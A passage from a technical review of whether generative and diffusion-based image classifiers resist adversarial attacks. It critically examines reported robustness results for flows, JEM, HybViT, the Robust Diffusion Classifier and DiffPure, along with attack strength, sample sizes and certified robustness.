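The same arithmetic suggests that a wrong label won't make an image's likelihood unusually low. For the correct class to have a probability of 99.999%, its likelihood needs to exceed the others by only about 20 bits. (The paper gives this gap as about 6, in base-10 logarithms.) Likelihoods vary far more than that from one test image to the next, so a photograph of a cat has about as typical a likelihood when scored as a dog as when scored as a cat. This may also make the classifier easy to fool, since an attacker only has to shift a difference of some tens of bits between two totals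 of about 10,000.

### Attacks on the classifier and its detector

Fetaya and colleagues paired each classifier with a detector that rejects any image whose likelihood is too low. On MNIST, they set the threshold at 1.4 bits per value, which let every clean test digit through. On CIFAR-10, they set it at 4 bits, which rejected 21.4% of clean test images.

They used two attacks. The Carlini–Wagner attack follows gradients to find the smallest change, in Euclidean length, that alters the label. The boundary attack needs no gradients. It starts from an image the classifier already puts in a different class, then moves towards the original in small steps, keeping the label wrong.

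Each attack also had a version designed to evade the detector. The Carlini–Wagner version added a penalty for likelihoods below the detector's threshold. The boundary attack version treated rejection as an eleventh class, "non-image", and started from a real photograph or digit of the target class.

The table shows how often an attack changed the label without being rejected, first for the reweighted model and then for the split one. The ℓ2 limit was 1.5 on MNIST and 33/255 (about 0.13) on CIFAR-10, roughly a quarter of the usual CIFAR-10 limit of 0.5.

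| Dataset and attack | Aimed at the classifier only | Aimed at the detector too |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Carlini–Wagner | 0% / 1% | 17% / 14% |
| MNIST, boundary | 43% / 36% | 0% / 0% |
| CIFAR-10, Carlini–Wagner | 0% / 0% | 6% / 3% |
| CIFAR-10, boundary | 67% / 72% | 100% / 100% |

On CIFAR-10, the boundary attack succeeded every time, even at this small limit and with a detector strict enough to reject a fifth of clean images. Judged by the Carlini–Wagner results alone, the defence would have seemed fairly strong. Fetaya and colleagues note that Li and colleagues had found similar robustness on their two-class version of CIFAR-10 but had not tried the boundary attack.

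The paper describes its MNIST models as robust, which is generous. An attacker who ignored the detector still got past it 43% of the time on the reweighted model and 36% on the split one, and a real attacker could choose this simpler method over the more elaborate one. Without the detector, the two ordinary attacks fooled the MNIST classifiers between 80% and 100% of the time. ABS kept 80% accuracy at the same ℓ2 limit without rejecting any inputs. Still, the difference between the two datasets is large.

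### Digits on photographic backgrounds

The boundary attack moves between two real images, so Fetaya and colleagues examined the images in between. They blended pairs of images from different classes in varying proportions. A good model should assign a very low likelihood to an equal mixture of a frog and a truck.

On MNIST, likelihood fell sharply between the two digits, as hoped, and every blend passed the detector in only 0.5% of 1,487 pairs. On CIFAR-10, the blends were on average slightly more likely than the real photographs, and every blend passed in all 1,179 pairs. An attacker could therefore move from one class to another without entering any region to which the model assigned low likelihood.

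Fetaya and colleagues attributed the contrast to image content that is unrelated to class. If we know that a digit is a 3, we can predict most of its pixels from the average 3, but knowing that a photograph shows a cat doesn't tell us where the cat is, how it is sitting or what is behind it. Knowing the label saves at most 3.3 bits on either dataset, but there is much more else to describe in a CIFAR-10 photograph, which takes almost 11,000 bits, than in an MNIST digit (padded to 32 × 32), which takes about 1,000.

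To test the explanation, they replaced the black background of MNIST digits with grey versions of CIFAR-10 photographs. The same pixels still identify the digit, so classification remains easy, but a model of the whole image must also describe a photograph. They varied the difficulty by blurring the backgrounds by different amounts.

| Dataset | Clean accuracy | Bits per value |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99% | 1.10 |
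| Digits on heavily blurred photographs | 99% | 1.67 |
| Digits on slightly blurred photographs | 99% | 3.30 |
| Digits on sharp photographs | 98% | 4.58 |
| CIFAR-10 | 84% | 3.53 |

Accuracy hardly changed, but the images became harder to model than CIFAR-10. With sharp backgrounds, the blends again had likelihoods similar to those on CIFAR-10, even though the model classified the digits almost perfectly. So poor classification doesn't explain why the CIFAR-10 model accepts blends. Complexity in the irrelevant part of the image is enough to cause the problem.

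The experiment measured the likelihood of blends, however, and not resistance to attack. The link to robustness is an inference from the way the boundary attack works, and a stronger model soon put it in doubt. (Fetaya and colleagues also prove that even a nearly perfect generative model can be open to attacks that its likelihood doesn't reveal.)

### Classifying with a score-based model

*Score-Based Generative Classifiers* (Zimmermann, Schott and colleagues, 2021) used an early form of diffusion model. Lukas Schott had previously led the work on ABS. The "score" is the gradient of the log-likelihood with respect to the image, which gives the direction in which a small change would make the image more probable. A network learns to estimate this gradient for images with different amounts of added noise.

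The score makes it possible to turn noise into an image gradually, and also to run the process backwards. With the random part removed, each image follows one fixed path to a point z in pure noise, much as a normalizing flow carries each image to one z. The likelihood has the same two parts as before:

log p(x|y) = log p(z) + ∫ ∇·f(x(t), t, y) dt

Here f is the velocity along the path, computed from the score, and ∇·f measures how fast neighbouring paths spread apart at each moment. The integral replaces the determinant used in an ordinary flow. The label y is an extra input to the network, so each class has its own path. To classify an image, the program follows all ten paths and picks the label with the highest likelihood.

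Zimmermann and colleagues used one network for all classes. They report that training ten separate networks, as ABS does, led to instability and overfitting because each network had only a tenth of the data.

The classifier reached 95.04% clean accuracy at 3.11 bits per value, beating the best flow of Fetaya and colleagues on both measures. Its accuracy nearly matched the 95.42% of a comparable discriminative network. It was trained with a likelihood objective and no heavy weight on the label. A model trained this way can therefore learn the classes, although the bit count shows why likelihood training gives it little incentive to do so.

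Under PGD, the classifier's robust accuracy was zero at both an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 and an ℓ2 limit of 0.5. Zimmermann and colleagues attacked only 216 images because a single forward and backward pass took about 90 minutes on a data-centre GPU. Since every attack succeeded, the small sample hardly matters and gradient masking isn't a concern.

The model was only slightly more accurate than the discriminative network on a standard set of image corruptions, such as blur, fog and noise. It averaged 76.24%, compared with 74.42% for the network. But this kind of model is trained to remove noise, which gives it an advantage on noisy images. When Zimmermann and colleagues left out the noise corruptions, its average accuracy was 75.71%, below the discriminative network's 80.21%.

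They also repeated the blending test on 500 pairs of images, and the blends had lower likelihoods than the original photographs, as they should. The model lacked the fault that Fetaya and colleagues had found in theirs, yet it was completely vulnerable. High likelihoods for blends may have helped the boundary attack against Glow, but a generative classifier can be vulnerable without them.

Zimmermann and colleagues suggest two other reasons why the success on MNIST did not carry over. The first is that pixel distance suits digits better than photographs, a weakness Li and colleagues had suspected in Deep Bayes. The ABS guarantee rests on that distance, and the score-based model has no guarantee even very close to a training image. The second is that robustness may require a short latent code like the one in ABS, while a score-based model has as many latent values as the image has pixel values.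 Both ideas fit the results, but the paper tests neither.

### Reading an ordinary classifier as an energy model

Both the flow and the score-based model compute a normalised likelihood for each class. *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model* (Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues, 2019) obtains a generative classifier more directly, by reinterpreting the logits of an ordinary network.

An energy-based model assigns each input a number called its energy, and inputs with lower energy are more probable. Grathwohl and colleagues treated each logit as a negative energy for the image and label together. If f(x)[y] is the logit for class y, then

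p(x, y) = exp(f(x)[y]) / Z  and  p(x) = Σ exp(f(x)[y]) / Z

where the sum runs over the classes and Z is a constant that makes the total probability 1. Dividing the first expression by the second gives the usual class probabilities, and Z cancels. Nobody can compute Z for images, but the classifier doesn't need it.

Ordinary classifier training uses only the differences between logits, not their overall level. If a two-class network gives one image the logits 5 and 2 and another 3 and 0, it assigns the first class a probability of about 95% for both. An energy-based model also uses the overall level, which makes the first image e² ≈ 7.4 times as probable as the second. Grathwohl and colleagues trained this level to model how probable each image is, and called the result a joint energy-based model (JEM). *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) counts JEMs as generative classifiers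 because they model p(x, y) and not just p(y|x).

JEM is trained to maximise log p(y|x) + log p(x). Maximising the first term is ordinary classifier training. To increase the second, each training step raises the model's score for real images and lowers it for images that the model itself generates. JEM generates these images with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which repeatedly changes the pixels in the direction that raises the score (lowers the energy) and adds a little random noise each time. JEM took 20 SGLD steps per training step, starting from random noise 5% of the time and otherwise from images in a store of 10,000 earlier samples.

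JEM reached 92.9% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 93.6% for the same architecture with ordinary training. Its accuracy depended heavily on how Grathwohl and colleagues factored the likelihood, and fell to 30.1% when they trained it on log p(x|y) without a separate classification term.

### The original claim for JEM's robustness

Grathwohl and colleagues expected JEM to be robust because its training resembles adversarial training. Both follow gradients to produce images that strongly activate the network, then adjust the weights to reduce that activation. But JEM's samples start as noise and can move anywhere in image space, while adversarial training searches within a small distance of real images, where an attacker will also search.

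They also used SGLD at test time. A few steps starting from an altered image should move it to a nearby image with a higher probability under the model, which might undo the attack. They tested JEM with 0, 1 and 10 of these refinement steps.

The evaluation was careful for its time. The attacker could take gradients through the refinement steps and averaged them over five random runs to reduce noise. PGD used 40 steps and 20 random restarts. Two gradient-free attacks were less effective than PGD, which suggested that gradient masking did not explain the results. The attacks required so much computation that the test covered only 300 images.

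JEM was considerably more robust than the same network with ordinary training, even without refinement, and each increase in refinement steps made it more robust. Grathwohl and colleagues acknowledged that it was less robust than adversarially trained networks at many perturbation limits, but noted that a single JEM model resisted both ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks, whereas each competing network was trained against the type of attack used to test it. They expected more refinement steps to help further but lacked the resources to test this.

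An earlier energy-based model by Du and Mordatch was more robust than JEM at large ℓ∞ limits, and more robust than the adversarially trained network at the largest limit. But it classified only 49.1% of clean images correctly.

JEM was also hard to train. Runs regularly diverged, and Grathwohl and colleagues had to restart them with different settings.

### Higher accuracy and a common test

Yang, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Your ViT is Secretly a Hybrid Discriminative-Generative Diffusion Model*, wanted JEM's combination of abilities without the slow and unstable sampling. Their HybViT is a vision transformer, a network that divides an image into patches and relates each patch to all the others. It learns two tasks with the same weights: naming the class of a clean image, and predicting the noise in a noisy one. The loss is

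L = classification loss + 100 × noise-prediction loss

The second term trains HybViT as a diffusion model and replaces JEM's log p(x). Training took 31 hours on one GPU, compared with 101 for JEM. Clean accuracy was 95.9%, slightly below the 96.5% that the same transformer reached when trained only to classify.

However, HybViT is a discriminative classifier at test time. Learning to remove noise shapes its features, but it takes the label directly from its classification output and never compares how well the image fits each class. In Yang and colleagues' own test with PGD, it was about as robust as the plain transformer, so the generative training added little or no robustness. Both were more robust than a convolutional baseline.

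Chen, Dong and colleagues (2023) later compared the three models in *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model*, testing each with AutoAttack on the same 512 CIFAR-10 test images.

| Model | Source of the label | Clean accuracy | ℓ∞, limit 8/255 | ℓ2, limit 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score-based classifier | Ten likelihoods compared | 95.04% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| HybViT | Direct prediction | 95.90% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
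| JEM | Logits trained as energies | 92.90% | 8.20% | 26.37% |

The models with the best clean accuracy have no robustness at these limits. JEM's results of 8.20% and 26.37% are well above zero, which supports part of the original claim. But the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues keeps about 44% accuracy under AutoAttack at the same ℓ∞ limit, so JEM's advantage over an ordinary classifier is of little practical use.

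The comparison also suggests that likelihood does not determine robustness. The score-based classifier models images well and relies entirely on class likelihoods, as the theory requires, but it is less robust than JEM, which cannot compute a normalised likelihood. One plausible reason is that JEM's training already includes a weak form of the attacker's search.

### Energy models trained on adversarial examples

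*Your Classifier Can Do More* (Diao and Hong, 2025) describes the robustness of JEMs as "far inferior" to that of adversarial training. But adversarial training reduces clean accuracy and produces a network that can't generate images. The paper proposes energy-based joint distribution adversarial training (EB-JDAT), which is intended to combine the strengths of both approaches.

JEM learns the joint distribution of clean images and labels, and EB-JDAT adds adversarial versions of the images to that distribution. Like ordinary adversarial training, EB-JDAT solves a min-max problem, but one defined on energies. Training makes the energies of clean, adversarial and generated images similar, so that an altered image of a cat is about as probable under the model as the original.

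Diao and Hong report state-of-the-art robustness on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and subsets of ImageNet, with clean accuracy close to JEM's and generated images of competitive quality. They use AutoAttack for their CIFAR-10 comparison with adversarially trained networks.

Most of this robustness probably comes from training on adversarial examples, which is the main thing EB-JDAT adds to JEM. JEM already had the energy model and was far less robust. The energy model seems to reduce the loss of clean accuracy and make it possible to generate images. That would be a useful improvement to adversarial training, but it doesn't support the idea that a classifier becomes robust by learning what images look like.

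## Diffusion classifiers under attack on CIFAR-10

The best evidence that a generative classifier can be robust on photographs comes from *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model*, which also supplied the AutoAttack comparison of JEM, HybViT and the score-based classifier. Chen and colleagues turned a diffusion model into a CIFAR-10 classifier without training it on any attack, and reported 75.67% robust accuracy at the usual ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, higher than any adversarially trained network in their comparison. But their system has two stages, and one is much harder to attack properly than the other.

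### Classifying by removing noise

A diffusion model learns from images with random noise added. For an image x and a noise level t, the noisy copy is

x_t = α_t x + σ_t ε

where ε is a standard normal random number for each value in the image, α_t scales the image down and σ_t sets the strength of the noise. At the lowest level the copy looks like the original, and at the highest it is almost pure noise. The network receives the noisy copy, the noise level and a class label y, and predicts ε. Training reduces the squared error of that prediction.

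The label helps the network. A faint pointed shape in a noisy picture could be an ear or an accident of the noise, and a network that has the label "cat" should treat it as an ear more readily than one with the label "truck". The diffusion classifier works backwards from this:

1. Pick a noise level and add random noise to the image.
2. Have the network predict the noise under each of the ten labels.
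3. Measure how far each prediction is from the noise actually added.
4. Repeat over many noise levels and average the errors for each label, giving each level a fixed weight w_t.
5. Choose the label with the smallest average error.

In symbols, the error for label y and the resulting class probability are

error(y) = E[ w_t ‖ε_θ(x_t, t, y) − ε‖² ]

p(y|x) = exp(−error(y)) / Σ exp(−error(y′))

where ε_θ is the network's prediction, E is the average over noise levels and random noise, and the sum runs over all labels y′. This is Bayes' rule with an equal prior for every class. Apart from a small constant, −error(y) is the ELBO for log p(x|y), so the classifier uses the bound in place of the true likelihood. That is harmless if the bound is equally tight for all classes. If it were loose for cats and tight for dogs, the classifier would lean towards dogs.

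Suppose the average errors are 2,410 for "cat", 2,415 for "dog" and 2,440 for "truck". The cat–dog difference is only about 0.2% of either total, but it gives "cat" a probability of 99.3%. An attacker who shifts that difference by slightly more than 5 changes the label. Fetaya and colleagues, who counted bits, also found that the decision depended on a small difference between two large numbers.

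The method is slow. With ten labels and 1,000 noise levels, an ordinary class-conditional model would need 10,000 passes through the network for each image. Chen and colleagues modified the last layer so that one pass predicts the noise under all ten labels at once, a design they call multi-head diffusion. Every label is then judged on the same noisy copies, so luck in the noise affects the comparison less. *ADBM* (2024), which proposes a competing defence, still puts the cost of their full system at several hundred times its own. (The number of classes makes this a more serious problem on ImageNet.)

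On its own, the diffusion classifier had a clean accuracy of 93.55%. Its accuracy fell to 35.94% under ℓ∞ attacks with a limit of 8/255 and to 76.95% under ℓ2 attacks with a limit of 0.5.

These numbers are surprisingly good next to those of the score-based classifier of Zimmermann and colleagues, whose accuracy fell to 0% at both limits. Both methods compare ten class likelihoods from a network trained on noisy images, but the score-based classifier follows one fixed path per class, while the diffusion classifier averages over many noisy copies of the image. The added noise partly masks a small perturbation, so the average should change more slowly as an attacker alters the image. *Diffusion Models Are Certifiably Robust Classifiers* (Chen, 2024) later used this kind of smoothness to prove robustness. Smoothness is a plausible explanation for the gap, but the two classifiers also used different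 networks, so the comparison is not a controlled experiment.

### Moving the image before classifying it

An ℓ∞ robust accuracy of 35.94% is far below what adversarial training achieves. Looking for the cause, Chen and colleagues found that the network's noise-prediction error on adversarial images was much larger than an ideal model's. Either the model estimated the probability of such images poorly, or the ELBO was far below the true likelihood for them.

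To address both problems, they modify the image before classifying it so that the model handles it better. Ideally, they would reduce the model's prediction error under the correct label, but that label is unknown before classification. They instead reduce the error of the model's prediction without a label, which raises a lower bound on log p(x), the unconditional log-likelihood of the image. They call this likelihood maximization.

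Each step picks one random noise level and one random noise pattern, computes the gradient of the error with respect to the pixels, and adjusts the image to lower the error. Momentum carries part of each step over into the next. Each pixel value must stay within 8/255 of its starting value, a limit meant to stop the image drifting into another class. The diffusion classifier then labels the adjusted image. Together, the adjustment and the classifier are called the Robust Diffusion Classifier (RDC).

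The procedure is close to PGD run by the defender. If an attacker has raised a red value from 120 to 128, the defender's allowance is just enough to return it to 120. But the defender doesn't have the original image, and the same allowance could instead raise the value to 136. JEM's refinement steps at test time used a similar idea.

### What RDC achieved

The paper tests the usual ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks and a spatial attack, StAdv. StAdv bends the picture slightly by shifting pixels, which can change individual pixel values a lot while the picture still looks normal.

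| Model | Clean accuracy | ℓ∞, limit 8/255 | ℓ2, limit 0.5 | Spatial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained against ℓ∞ attacks | 93.36% | 70.90% | 69.73% | 2.93% |
| Network trained against ℓ2 attacks | 95.90% | 53.32% | 84.77% | 5.08% |
| Diffusion classifier alone | 93.55% | 35.94% | 76.95% | 93.55% |
| RDC | 89.85% | 75.67% | 82.03% | 89.45% |

Likelihood maximization lowers clean accuracy by nearly four points but raises accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks by about 40 points. It makes much less difference under ℓ2 attacks, against which the diffusion classifier was already fairly robust.

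The network trained against ℓ2 attacks beats RDC under ℓ2, but RDC does well against all three attacks, while each adversarially trained network is much weaker against types of attack it wasn't trained on. RDC's accuracy averaged 82.38% over the three attacks, compared with 47.85% for the better of the two adversarially trained networks. Most of that difference comes from the spatial attack.

The spatial results deserve some suspicion. The diffusion classifier had the same accuracy under the spatial attack as on clean images, while the attack succeeded almost every time against the adversarially trained networks. Perhaps averaging over noisy copies makes a classifier robust to slight bending of the image, but an attack with useless gradients would give the same result. One check, which Athalye and colleagues recommend, is to increase the permitted distortion until the attack should succeed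 and see whether it does.

### The size of the test

Attacking RDC takes so much computation that Chen and colleagues used only 512 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Small subsets are common in evaluations of defences of this kind. *Divide and Conquer* (2025), which proposes a purification method, also used 512 images because of the computation that adaptive attacks require.

For a measured accuracy p on n randomly chosen images, the 95% margin of error is about

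1.96 × √( p(1 − p) / n )

With p = 0.7567 and n = 512, the margin of error is 3.7 percentage points, so RDC's accuracy under this attack on the full test set could reasonably be from 72% to 79%. Its lead over the adversarially trained network is 4.77 points, or about 24 images. If the two models had been tested on separate random samples, the margin of error on the difference would be 5.4 points, and the lead could be due to chance. Testing both on the same images narrows that margin by an amount that depends on how often the models disagree. RDC probably did outperform the network under the attacks used, but the lead is too small to be certain.

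The 512-image sample doesn't seem to have been unusually easy. The adversarially trained network scored 70.90% on it, and the largest model from the same training method scores 70.69% on the full test set, according to RobustBench.

The samples for the other datasets were even smaller. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes and images of the same size as CIFAR-10, RDC had 53.12% accuracy under attack at 8/255, measured on 128 images. The margin of error is almost nine points either way, but the low end of that range is still slightly above the accuracy of the best adversarially trained models, which is in the low to mid-forties. Sampling error alone therefore probably doesn't explain RDC's lead.

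The evidence is weaker on Restricted ImageNet, which groups some of ImageNet's classes into nine broad ones. RDC kept 58.40% accuracy at a perturbation limit of 4/255, compared with 56.64% for its closest rival. The test used only 256 images, so the lead is four or five images and well within the six-point margin of error. These results give no good reason to prefer either method. The task also avoids most of the difficulty ImageNet poses for a generative classifier, because it has nine classes instead of 1,000.

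### How thorough the attack was

Sampling error is the difference between the measured accuracy and the accuracy on all images under the same attack. A better attack could lower accuracy by much more than this difference.

An exact attack on RDC has to backpropagate through every step of likelihood maximization. Each step itself contains a gradient computation through a large network, and the memory required grows with the number of steps. Chen and colleagues used exact gradients only against a one-step version of RDC. Against the full version, they used BPDA (backward pass differentiable approximation). Their attack ran likelihood maximization normally in the forward pass, but computed the gradient as if that stage had left the image unchanged.

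The shortcut is reasonable because the likelihood maximization stage moves each pixel by at most 8/255, but it ignores how the stage will respond to a particular perturbation. An attacker with the exact gradient could look for perturbations that the stage fails to remove, or even makes worse.

Under exact gradients, the one-step version kept 69.53% accuracy, slightly less than the adversarially trained network's 70.90%. Part of the drop from 75.67% must come from weakening the defence and part may come from strengthening the attack, but these numbers can't separate the two effects. RDC has beaten adversarial training only under the approximate attack.

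Chen and colleagues offer evidence against gradient masking. They found that the gradient changed very little from one random draw to the next, so an attacker isn't following a mostly random direction. This answers a common objection to randomised defences, but it doesn't settle whether the gradient from the shortcut is the right one to follow, because a consistent gradient can still leave out something important.

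In a more worrying experiment, they paired likelihood maximization with an ordinary classifier instead of the diffusion classifier. This combination had 71.68% robust accuracy under ℓ∞ attack when it used one random noise level at each step, but only 2.34% when they averaged the error over all noise levels.

The averaged version's collapse suggests that the randomness of the steps produced nearly all of the measured robustness. If raising the likelihood had protected the classifier, the averaged version should have done at least as well, because it follows the likelihood bound more accurately. Randomness can provide real robustness by making it hard for any fixed perturbation to work every time, but it has also made many evaluations misleading.

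RDC may not collapse in the same way, because its second stage is a diffusion classifier that keeps 35.94% accuracy under attack on its own, while an ordinary classifier keeps roughly none. But the other 40 points of RDC's accuracy come from the first stage, which looks doubtful and which the main attack doesn't differentiate through.

### DiffPure as a precedent

DiffPure, a closely related defence, provides a precedent for a large correction. Nie and colleagues introduced this purification method in 2022. It adds noise to the input, uses a diffusion model to remove the noise, and passes the cleaned image to an ordinary classifier. The added noise is supposed to bury the attacker's changes so that the diffusion model removes both.

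DiffPure's original robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 71.29% at the ℓ∞ limit of 8/255. Chen and colleagues reduced this to 44.53% by attacking it with exact gradients and a suitable step size. Under ℓ2 the drop was smaller, from 80.60% to 75.59%.

They also looked at how the attack succeeded. It could not make the diffusion model produce an image of the wrong class, so a cat still looked like a cat. But some of the perturbation survived the cleaning and misled the ordinary classifier. They therefore used the diffusion model itself as the classifier, which removes the component that failed.

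This history is a good argument for the second stage of RDC, but also a reason for caution about the first, which Chen and colleagues acknowledge is a form of purification. DiffPure also started with robust accuracy just above 70%, and lost 27 points when attacked with exact gradients. Their paper does not include an equivalent test of the full RDC.

Purification papers now usually include attacks of this sort. *Divide and Conquer*, for example, runs PGD for 200 steps and averages each gradient over random draws. Simpler input defences still do much worse against an attacker who knows about them. In *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026), which studies AI agents that read web pages as images, adding random noise to the page gave the agents 39.6% accuracy against an attacker who didn't know about the defence and 12.1% against one who did.

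### The "optimal" classifier

Chen and colleagues also argue that diffusion classifiers are robust in principle. They derive the best possible noise predictor for a fixed set of images, build a diffusion classifier from it, and attack that classifier with AutoAttack. It kept 100% robust accuracy under both ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks, which they take as support for the idea that a sufficiently accurate model of images would classify robustly.

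The catch is in the set of images. It contains the test images, with their correct labels, as well as the training images.

To see why this matters, consider what the best predictor does. It receives a noisy copy and a label, and knows that the copy came from one of the stored images with that label. Its best guess of the noise is an average over those images, with weights that fall off quickly with distance:

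weight of stored image i ∝ exp( −‖x_t − α_t x_i‖² / 2σ_t² )

At low noise levels, nearly all the weight goes to the closest stored image, so the error for a label depends mainly on the distance between the input and the closest images with that label. These levels also count most in the total error, so the classifier in effect returns the label of the nearest stored image.

If an attacker alters a test photograph of a cat by up to 8/255 per value, the altered copy is at most 1.74 in Euclidean distance from the original, which is in the stored set under "cat". A dog photograph could be the nearest stored image only if it were within 1.74 of the altered copy, and so within about 3.5 of the original cat. A distance of 3.5 is a typical difference of 16/255 per value across the 3,072 values, so the dog and cat photographs would be near-duplicates.

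The attack therefore fails because the classifier already had access to the correct answer. By the same argument, a plain nearest-neighbour classifier that stored the test set would be almost perfectly robust, with no diffusion model. This would hold even if the labels were assigned at random, as long as the stored and test labels matched.

A more informative version would store only the training images. The nearest training image to a new cat photo is often not a cat, because two photos can be close in pixel distance when, for example, their backgrounds are similar. That classifier would make many errors even without an attack. Real diffusion models do better on new images because they don't fit the training set perfectly, so the formula for the "optimal" model leaves out the ability to generalize, which a useful classifier needs.

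### Where the robustness comes from

Chen and colleagues trained the same network with cross-entropy, the standard classification loss, and its robust accuracy was 0%.

This rules out the architecture as the explanation. It is also some evidence against gradient masking, because the attack evidently found adversarial examples easily for a network of this design. The remaining difference is that the partly robust network was trained to predict noise, while the network that was not robust was trained only to separate the classes.

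Huang and colleagues found something similar when they used diffusion models to assist adversarial training. They trained a classifier to make its internal features resemble those of a diffusion model, which raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. When they replaced the diffusion model with a network of the same design trained to classify noisy images, robust accuracy fell from 64.09% to 62.62%, below the result with no such guidance. The benefit therefore depended on the network learning to remove noise, not just on its exposure to noise.

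Learning to remove noise isn't enough either, since HybViT and the score-based classifier both learned to do this and had no robustness at the same limits. Unlike them, the diffusion classifier reaches a decision by testing every label against many noisy copies of the image. These results suggest that both the training and the decision method matter, although no single experiment varies the two separately.

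Attempts to keep the features and drop the slow comparison have been less successful. *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers* (2025) trained small classifiers on the internal features of a frozen diffusion model. One of them reached 56% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, but clean accuracy ranged from only 71% to 82% across the models. Huang and colleagues report that this approach becomes substantially less robust when the attacker averages gradients over the random noise. In their own test with the noise fixed, diffusion features resisted very small perturbations better than an ordinary network's features did, but needed adversarial training to be competitive at the usual perturbation limits.

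### RDC against adversarial training in 2026

No independent group seems to have published an attack on RDC. This is weak evidence that RDC is robust, since attacking it takes a lot of compute and it falls outside RobustBench's rules. Nobody appears to have examined it as closely as Tramèr and colleagues examined Deep Bayes.

Other researchers have started to treat the robustness of diffusion classifiers as established. *Emotion Diffusion Classifier with Adaptive Margin Discrepancy Training for Facial Expression Recognition* (2026) describes them as more robust than discriminative classifiers. The paper tests its own diffusion classifiers for facial expressions with three general-purpose attacks: Square Attack, the version of PGD used in AutoAttack, and Pixle, which rearranges pixels. These are useful checks, but a defence with several random stages needs to be tested with attacks designed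 for it.

Adversarial training has improved considerably since the RDC paper. As of April 2026, the top network on RobustBench had 93.68% clean and 73.71% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, after training with an additional 300 million synthetic images. Robust accuracy also depends on the type of attack. The second-place network, MeanSparse, which adds an operation to an already trained network, scored 75.28% under AutoAttack but 73.10% under an attack that accounted for the added operation.

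The highest robust accuracy for an adversarially trained network appears to be 74.97%, with 95.76% clean accuracy. Wu, Song and colleagues, in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (2025), achieved it by training a larger model, a vision transformer, for much longer with standard adversarial training. The 2026 copy of the RobustBench leaderboard doesn't list their network.

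| Model | Clean accuracy | ℓ∞, limit 8/255 | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| RDC | 89.85% | 75.67% | AutoAttack with approximate gradients, 512 images |
| RDC with one step | not given here | 69.53% | Exact gradients |
| Wu and colleagues' transformer | 95.76% | 74.97% | AutoAttack |
| Top RobustBench network | 93.68% | 73.71% | AutoAttack |

RDC's lead over the transformer is now 0.7 points, or about four images out of 512, and the transformer makes fewer than half as many errors on clean images. Under ℓ2 attacks with a limit of 0.5, a version of the transformer trained for that limit keeps 86.06% accuracy, four points more than RDC. The results for adversarial training are also more reliable, because AutoAttack tests ordinary networks more strictly than randomised ones. RDC may still have an advantage against kinds of change not used in training, if the spatial attack results hold up.

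Diffusion models have also become an important source of images for adversarial training. Wu and colleagues varied the share of generated images in the training data of a smaller transformer. Its accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack was 56.85% when it was trained only on real images and 73.77% when 90% of the images came from a diffusion model. The classifier is discriminative and needs a single pass per image, so the diffusion model adds computation only to training.

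Further gains may be possible. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) summarises earlier work in which robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rises with model and dataset size but levels off near 90%. This is partly because some images altered within the 8/255 limit also fool people, and no classifier should be expected to recover their original labels.

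## Certified robustness of diffusion classifiers

A certificate is a proof that no change to a particular image within a certain distance, the certified radius, can alter the prediction. The proof covers every attack within that radius, whereas a stronger attack can overturn a good experimental result, as the re-evaluation of DiffPure showed. The guaranteed distances for ABS on MNIST were certified radii.

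Chen, who also led the work on RDC, proved two kinds of certificate in *Diffusion Models Are Certifiably Robust Classifiers*. The first is for the diffusion classifier itself and covers only very small changes to the image. The second is for a modified classifier, which takes a vote over noisy copies of the image, and it covers larger changes.

### A limit on how fast the scores can change

The diffusion classifier scores each label by its average error over many noisy copies of the image. If an attacker changes the image slightly, the distribution of noisy copies shifts by the same amount. When the noise is much wider than this shift, the old and new distributions overlap almost completely, so the average of any bounded quantity can change only a little, however erratic the network's outputs are on individual copies.

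If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 and the attacker's change has a Euclidean length of 0.1, the average of a quantity that always lies between 0 and 1 can change by at most 0.08, whatever the number of pixels.

Chen uses this argument to limit the change in each class probability:

|p(y|x + δ) − p(y|x)| ≤ L ‖δ‖₂

L = (1 / 2√2) · (√(2/π) + 2/√D) · (1/T) Σ w_t / σ_t

Here D is the number of values in the image, T is the number of noise levels, and w_t and σ_t are the weight and noise strength at each level. L is called a Lipschitz constant. The proof requires the network's outputs to stay between 0 and 1, which clipping ensures, but it doesn't require a limit on how sharply the network responds to its input. The size of the image matters little, because 2/√D is only 0.04 for CIFAR-10, while √(2/π) is 0.80.

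Let pA be the probability of the predicted class and pB that of the runner-up. At worst, an attack lowers pA and raises pB at the maximum rate L, so the prediction cannot change within a distance of (pA − pB) / (2L). Even with pA = 1 and pB = 0, this distance is only about 0.39.

The average radius was much smaller, at 0.0002 with the classifier's derived weights. Changing one colour value by the smallest step in an 8-bit image moves the image by 0.0039, so a certificate of that size covers no change that such an image can store. Giving every noise level the same weight raised the average to 0.009, and ignoring all levels up to σ = 0.5 raised it to 0.156. The 0.156 figure applies to a different classifier from the one that Chen and colleagues attacked, and Chen cautions that reweighting may reduce actual robustness because the classifier then relies on noisier copies.

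The certificate is weak partly because it assumes that the probabilities change at the maximum rate all the way along the attacker's path. Chen searched for steep slopes on CIFAR-10 and found none above 0.02, which suggests that the classifier is smoother than the proof guarantees. The search doesn't prove this, because it could have missed steeper slopes, just as an attack can miss adversarial examples.

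### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing gives larger radii by using the class probabilities at each image. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter established its standard form in 2019. The method adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to the image many times, classifies every noisy copy, and returns the label with the most votes. If the leading label wins a share pA of the votes and the runner-up a share pB, the vote can't change within an ℓ2 distance of

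R = (σ/2) (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

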